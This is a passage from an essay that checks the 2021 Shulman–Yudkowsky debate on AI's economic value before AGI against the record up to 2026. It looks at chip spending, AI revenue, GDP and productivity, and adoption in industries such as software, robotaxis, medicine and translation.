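Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in net income on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, but Shulman's claim was about its customers. The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products that quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses bought the remaining $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year before.

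If Nvidia's sales stayed at this level, its customers would eventually have to earn about $430 billion a year from the chips to cover what they paid for them, not counting buildings and electricity. Their total investment is larger. In January and February 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors to expect combined capital spending of roughly $500 billion that year, much of it for AI.

The companies that sell AI models earn much less than this. In *AI wasn't overhyped*, Benjamin Todd (2026) counted $100 billion of combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by July. Annualised revenue is recent sales scaled up to a full year, and it depends on how a company accounts for its sales. Axios reported in October that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, and that the comparable figure without those sales was about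 $50 billion.

OpenAI also made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). According to a headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, most of an AI company's costs are for computing, so the losses are direct evidence on whether spending on chips is profitable.

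A loss of this kind doesn't prove that the models lose money. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave an example in a 2025 interview. Suppose a company spends $100 million to train a model that earns $200 million the following year, when the company also spends $1 billion on the next model. It reports a loss of $800 million that year, although the first model earned twice what it cost. The argument is correct as far as it goes, but it assumes that the billion-dollar model will also earn back its cost, which gets harder to guarantee as the sums grow. A company also can't charge the same price for a model for long. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level.

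Revenue at the two companies also excludes much of what the chips are used for. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that a large part of the world's AI computing power belongs to firms outside the leading laboratories. Google and Meta, for example, use AI to choose search results and advertisements, and the returns appear in their ordinary sales. Shulman was referring to this kind of use in 2021 when he spoke of big technology companies adding AI to their own services.

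Firms that buy AI services, rather than chips, report modest gains. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not risen. This is weaker evidence against Shulman than it looks, because profit is a poor measure of value when everyone can buy the same tool. If all the accountants in a city halve the time they spend on a tax return, competition may push down their fees until their profits are back where they started. Their customers would have gained, but a survey of the accountants' profits would miss it. The flat share is still surprising, given how much the models improved that year.

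Shulman's claim about net value remains open, and investors don't know the answer either. Xinhua's *Huang's Nvidia return lifts markets, raises governance concerns* (2026) quotes an investment manager who said that Huang's return left their questions about returns on AI infrastructure unanswered. Five years of repeat purchases by well-informed companies are some evidence that the chips are worth buying, but weaker evidence than usual, because each company also fears falling behind the others and Nvidia invests in several of its own customers.

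### Growth and productivity

Yudkowsky expected "business-as-usual in GDP", and so far he has been right. World output grew by a little over 3% a year from 2022 to 2025, about the same as the old trend. US growth stayed between about 2% and 3% a year. The annual rate then reached 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios, but single quarters in 2023 and 2025 had also passed 4%. Christiano's test requires about 19% a year for four years, and growth is still far below even the 7% in his proposed bet with Yudkowsky.

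Productivity should show the effect of useful AI more directly, because AI lets people produce more in an hour. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming fell in 2022, recovered in 2023 and grew by around 2% or more in each of the next two years. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. This growth is faster than in the 2010s, but it matches the average since 1947 and is near the bottom of the range for the past two years. AI could be adding half a percentage point to it without anyone being able to separate that effect from other causes.

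AI does appear in the growth figures through companies' spending on data centres. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only about 4% of GDP. Excluding that investment, growth was close to zero. Furman cautioned that the economy might still have grown without AI, since interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and other industries might have invested more.

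Imports reduce the effect of data centre spending on GDP, which is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. If a company builds a $35 billion data centre in the United States and spends $20 billion of that on imported chips and servers, the project adds only $15 billion to American GDP. Data centre spending adds to GDP growth only if it rises from year to year.

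Shulman predicted that value would "leak out" of AI before AGI. A boom in data centre construction shows only that investors believe him and hope to recover their costs. If the centres turn out to be worth much less than they cost, the boom will have raised GDP for a few years but created little lasting value.

### What GDP leaves out

GDP records what people pay, so it can miss most of the value of something free. A student who gets an hour of good tutoring from a free chatbot adds almost nothing to GDP. If she has stopped paying a human tutor, GDP may even fall though she is better off.

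Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, tried to measure this missing value. They asked Americans to choose between keeping access to generative AI for a month and giving it up for various sums of money. The average user wanted about $98. With 82 million users, that comes to

$98 × 12 months × 82 million ≈ $97 billion a year

for 2024, compared with about $7 billion that the main AI companies earned from these services in the United States. People's answers to such questions are uncertain, though, and a person who loses a chatbot can go back to a search engine that is also free.

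The estimate equals about a third of 1% of US GDP, built up over roughly two years, so even if it is right, it doesn't turn ordinary growth into a boom. GDP also missed most of the value of search engines and Wikipedia, so a fair comparison with earlier decades would require a similar correction to their growth.

### Billions of users and trillions of dollars

Near the end of the first evening, Yudkowsky said he could easily imagine a near future where billions of people use AI every day and it has generated trillions of dollars in value, and that he could write a science fiction story about it. But he thought such cheerful scenarios rarely came true, and he did not expect things to go that well.

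The first part of his story is now fairly close to true. More than a billion people use AI, and ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users by October 2025. But many AI users use it only occasionally. In a Gallup survey from the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and only 16% used it daily.

Trillions of dollars in value are further off. Nvidia is worth trillions, but its share price reflects expected future profits. The revenue of the two leading model companies and the estimated gain to American consumers are each around $100 billion a year. Users in other countries and gains inside firms would add to this, perhaps a lot, but the measured total is still well short of trillions. Yudkowsky underestimated how many people would use AI, but he hasn't yet been proved wrong about its economic value.

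When Shulman said chatbots could "more than double GDP", he meant chatbots that could coach manual workers in new skills and do most of the work in the industries he surveyed. Today's models do some of this, but the remark is not a failed forecast. He also explained why the doubling might never show up in the statistics. If AI could do so much, he said, much of the effort would go into AI research and the intelligence explosion, and before that point the weaknesses that stopped AI from automating research would also limit it elsewhere. His view is therefore harder to refute with GDP figures than the remark alone suggests, and closer to Yudkowsky's than either of them acknowledged that evening.

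### Which outcomes would separate the two views

Large AI revenue alongside ordinary growth fits Shulman's view that AI would produce value before AGI and Yudkowsky's view of GDP, but neither result is strong evidence. For example, if Shulman would have given AI companies a 60% chance of reaching $100 billion in annual revenue by now, and Yudkowsky 40%, the revenue multiplies the odds on Shulman's view by 1.5. If Shulman would have given ordinary growth through 2026 an 85% chance, and Yudkowsky 97%, the growth figures multiply the odds on Yudkowsky's view by about 1.1.

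Several years of GDP growth above 7% while AI still fell short of AGI would count heavily against Yudkowsky. If AGI arrived while growth was still 3% and most companies saw no effect on profit, that would count against Shulman, but less heavily, because he expected most of the gains to come late. A wave of bankruptcies among the chip buyers would weaken Shulman's claim about net value, whatever happened to GDP.

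GDP could become informative quite soon. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at $100 billion, is about 0.3% of US output. If it tripled in each of the next two years, it would rise by $200 billion in the first and $600 billion in the second. The second increase is about 2% of US GDP, which would be visible even after allowing for foreign customers and for AI services that merely replace other spending. But OpenAI's annualised revenue hardly changed between late September and the end of November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal. Two months is too short a period to establish a plateau. If revenue did level off at this point, AI companies' sales would remain too small to show up in national growth.

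## Use in particular industries: was regulation the main brake?

National output is too coarse a measure to show what keeps people from using AI. After surveying the economy, Shulman concluded that machines could not yet do enough cheaply enough, and that the law mostly wasn't in the way. Yudkowsky replied that there were "so many things one could imagine doing with current tech", and that nobody on Earth was doing them. His claim isn't limited to regulation, so it is also supported if a firm leaves a useful machine idle because its managers are slow or its contracts reward the old way of working.

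### Software

AI has spread very quickly in software, which is almost unregulated. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 84% of developers used AI tools or planned to. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found traces of coding agents, programs that write, run and correct code with little supervision, in roughly 16% to 23% of about 130,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Annualised revenue from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, passed $2.5 billion in February 2026, nine months after its general release. Light regulation may not be the reason, since AI companies have also trained their models especially hard on programming.

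The effect on output is harder to measure. In early 2025 METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 real tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. According to Dubach's summary, they took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. In a later experiment by METR (2026), with tools from late 2025, returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though both uncertainty ranges included a slowdown. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, because the experiment missed many of the developers and tasks that AI helps most.

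People's own estimates are higher. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers had been in the first experiment.

Code that passes its tests may still be unusable. SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, asks a model to fix real past problems in open-source projects and grades the fixes with automatic tests. METR (2026) asked four people who maintain such projects to review 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human fixes that the projects had adopted, so METR scored the models relative to that figure. A model whose changes were accepted 34% of the time scored 50%. Even after this adjustment, reviewers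 would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written, while others broke something else or didn't fix the problem. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and the models couldn't revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would.

Faster coding also helps less than one might expect, because Dubach puts it at only 25% to 35% of the work of making software. If coding takes 30% of the time and AI doubles its speed, total output grows by a factor of

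1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 ÷ 2) ≈ 1.18

and even instant coding would raise it by only 43%. Dubach cites figures in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes, but took 91% longer to review them and delivered software no faster. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that this implies coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. That is a big gain, but it could be far smaller than the growth in code.

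Many programmers say that agents became really useful only around the end of 2025. Simon Willison, a programmer who collects such accounts, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's view that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Paul Ford, who used to run a software consultancy, converted a large set of data with AI for fun and estimated that he would once have charged $350,000 for the work. METR's first experiment is a reason for some caution about these accounts, but several come from former sceptics. The main brake on software was the agents' limited ability until late 2025, and since then it has been organisation, as firms work out how to check and use so much code.

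### Driving

In 2021 Shulman said that regulators were keen to allow self-driving cars with humanlike accident rates, and that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, did not seem to have reached that standard. Waymo has now reached it. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a safety institute that US insurers fund, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Per mile, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

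| Area | Waymo's driverless miles to June 2026 | Reportable crashes against human drivers, 2021–2024 (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 4% more, from a small sample |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | not covered |

Waymo's own comparison covers 271.3 million miles and finds 82% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers, very close to the institute's figure. It also finds 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about 3 compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. The comparison leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had about three deaths over this distance, too few to show how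 Waymo compares on deaths alone.

Waymo's service has spread quickly from a small base. It gave more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas in February 2026. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) reports more than 500,000 a week in ten cities by June, and *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) lists 15 cities in October. But Waymo drove only 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, about 0.04% of the state's total, since Californians drive more than 300 billion miles a year.

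Cost is the main brake in most places. Alphabet's division for Waymo and other young businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that 47.9% of Waymo's California miles that quarter had no rider aboard. Waymo's staff also had to help a stopped car remotely about four times for every hundred rides.

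Waymo's approach partly answers Yudkowsky's point about nearly finished self-driving cars. The company keeps its cars to mapped areas and has people help with the hardest cases, which is cheaper than the fenced city he described. Investors valued Waymo at $126 billion, though it has yet to show that it can make money.

On freeways, the problem was the cars' driving ability. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after three had driven into a construction zone, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Waymo had paused freeway rides in May over similar incidents and resumed them in July after a software fix. After the ban, Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses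 all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

Politics kept Waymo out of two large markets. New York's governor proposed legalising commercial robotaxi pilots across the state, except in New York City, and withdrew the plan a month later. Popa attributes Waymo's exclusion from the city to local politicians, unions and the taxi lobby. After a union representing more than 70,000 app drivers objected, Massachusetts dropped a provision that would have allowed driverless taxis, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*. Shulman was right about regulators in Arizona and Texas, but he did not account for opposition in places where even safe robotaxis would threaten many drivers' jobs.

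### Warehouses and factories

Shulman thought software was the limiting factor for Amazon's warehouse robots, and that still seems mostly true. Amazon put its millionth robot to work in 2025, but most of its robots move shelves, carts and packages, which is much easier than handling a jumble of different objects. Vulcan, a robot with a sense of touch that Amazon introduced that year, can handle about three quarters of the types of items in its warehouses, and people still handle the rest.

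A robot can also do the job and still not be worth buying. Suppose a worker costs $20 an hour and picks 200 items in that time, while a robot costs $10 an hour and picks 100. Both cost ten cents an item, so the firm saves nothing by switching.

According to The New York Times, Amazon's automation team hoped in 2025 to avoid hiring more than 160,000 US workers by 2027 and save about 30 cents on each item. This supports Shulman, since Amazon needed no new law to make such plans.

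Factories around the world installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, roughly as many as in each of the previous three years. Better language models had not yet caused a boom in factory robots. Humanoid robots might change that, but the chipmaker GlobalFoundries will not begin testing Boston Dynamics' Atlas in its plants until early 2027. Newsroom America reports that neither company has said how many robots will take part or what they will do first. The main limit in both industries is what robots can do at a low enough cost.

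### Medicine and law

Shulman expected licensed professionals to pass on advice from AI and so serve more clients. In an American Medical Association survey, 66% of doctors said they used AI in 2024, up from 38% a year earlier, though often for notes and paperwork rather than diagnosis.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) tested something closer to what Shulman described. At 15 clinics in Nairobi, an OpenAI model checked clinicians' decisions in the background and warned them of possible mistakes. Across nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Clinicians could still ignore the warnings, and the study found no clear improvement in how patients felt afterwards.

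The Swedish MASAI trial, with more than 100,000 women, showed how AI could let doctors see more patients, which better advice alone doesn't do. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, AI picked out the low-risk scans that needed only one reader, which cut the number of readings by 44% while the screening found 29% more cancers. Hospitals could save this work without removing the doctor, but they had to reorganise screening.

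Patients can also consult AI without going through a doctor. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health. But a chatbot can't order a scan, and in almost all cases it can't prescribe. The law therefore limits how far AI can replace doctors, while the main limits on how much it helps them are organisational.

Lawyers have been slower. The American Bar Association found that 30% used AI in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Part of the reason is the models' limited ability. They sometimes invent court cases, and judges have fined lawyers who cited them. Another reason is billing. Under the association's 2024 guidance, a lawyer who charges by the hour can't bill for time that AI saved. If a ten-hour job now takes four, a firm that charges $400 an hour earns $1,600 instead of $4,000, unless it finds more work or changes how it charges. How firms are organised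 again looks like the main brake, and Yudkowsky's scepticism about feasible improvements fits this case well.

### Translation and customer service

Yudkowsky named "universal translators that finally work" as a place where the economy might start growing faster, and complained that GPT-2 had not led to them. Translation may already have been better than he thought. Readers of the LessWrong copy of the dialogue pointed to the small company DeepL. One reader called its translations often near-flawless, though studies disagreed on whether they were better than Google's. In 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the best systems in nine of eleven language pairs at an annual translation contest.

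Machine translation was already affecting trade before the dialogue. *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, 2019) found that a translation system eBay introduced in 2014 raised exports on the site by about 11%. Some of those sales may have moved to eBay from elsewhere, but Shulman's claim that translation would create value was reasonable.

Translators have lost some work. In *Lost in Translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared US areas with higher and lower use of Google Translate. They estimated that machine translation had slowed the profession's growth, preventing about 28,000 new translator jobs between 2010 and 2023.

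Yudkowsky said he would be much more impressed if translation significantly increased labour mobility and world GDP. There is little sign of that so far. An engineer from Bangladesh with a perfect translator still needs a visa to work in Germany, so immigration law is the main brake on this benefit. Shulman's survey of automation rules would have missed immigration law. Remote work avoids the visa, so it is a better place to look for an effect.

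Yudkowsky could imagine companies using chatbots to replace customer support staff they had already outsourced, "with a further drop in quality". Klarna, a Swedish payments company, did almost exactly this. It said in 2024 that its chatbot did the work of 700 agents, many of whom would have worked for outsourcing firms. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that cutting costs had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again, although it kept the chatbot.

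Results were better where AI helped people instead of replacing them. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied about 5,200 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as their company introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour, and customers treated them more politely. The Philippine outsourcing industry had 1.82 million workers in 2024 and expected to add more in 2025, so chatbots had not yet replaced outsourced staff on a large scale. The main brake was the chatbots' limited ability to handle harder cases.

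### Companions and coding

Yudkowsky gave "waifutech", or artificial girlfriends, as his example of a profitable use at the economic fringe. Shulman objected that this example understated the likely market more than tenfold. The research firm Appfigures expected companion apps to earn about $120 million from app stores in 2025. Claude Code's annualised revenue in early 2026 was $2.5 billion, about 21 times as much. Microsoft had sold 15 million subscriptions to its AI assistant for office work by January 2026. These would bring in $5.4 billion a year at the list price of $30 a month, though large customers often pay less.

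App-store figures miss AI companions that people pay for on websites, and some people use ordinary chatbots for company. But Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified only 1.9% of messages as relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% as games and role-play. Shulman was right about the proportions. This counts only slightly against Yudkowsky, because he had called the fringe economy possible, not likely.

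### Do rules arrive once AI is ready?

One reader of the dialogue suggested that an industry might look unregulated only because AI had not yet come "within striking range" of transforming it. Therapy in Illinois is a good example. Shulman had listed counselling among the jobs for chatbots. In August 2025, after millions of people had begun discussing their troubles with AI, the state banned companies from offering therapy by AI alone. Licensed therapists may use an AI's treatment recommendations only if they review and approve them, so they can pass on AI advice, as Shulman's professional does, but not mechanically.

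New York and Massachusetts fit the objection less well because they declined to remove an existing barrier, which looks more like Yudkowsky's vaccine story. California's freeway ban resulted from Waymo's mistakes, so it isn't evidence that success attracts regulation.

Rules have also loosened. In January 2026 Utah let an AI system renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one, after an initial period of human review. Software, where AI has probably changed daily work the most, has acquired no comparable restrictions. The objection is strongest where a state already licenses the work or where workers can organise against the change.

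Suppose Shulman would have given an 80% chance, and Yudkowsky 55%, that something other than regulation of AI would be the main brake in most of these industries by now. The record then multiplies the odds on Shulman's view by about 1.5. Driving is a reason not to use a much higher factor. Opposition kept Waymo out of New York City and Massachusetts while it still drove a tiny share of the country's miles, so a service that threatened most drivers' jobs could face much more.
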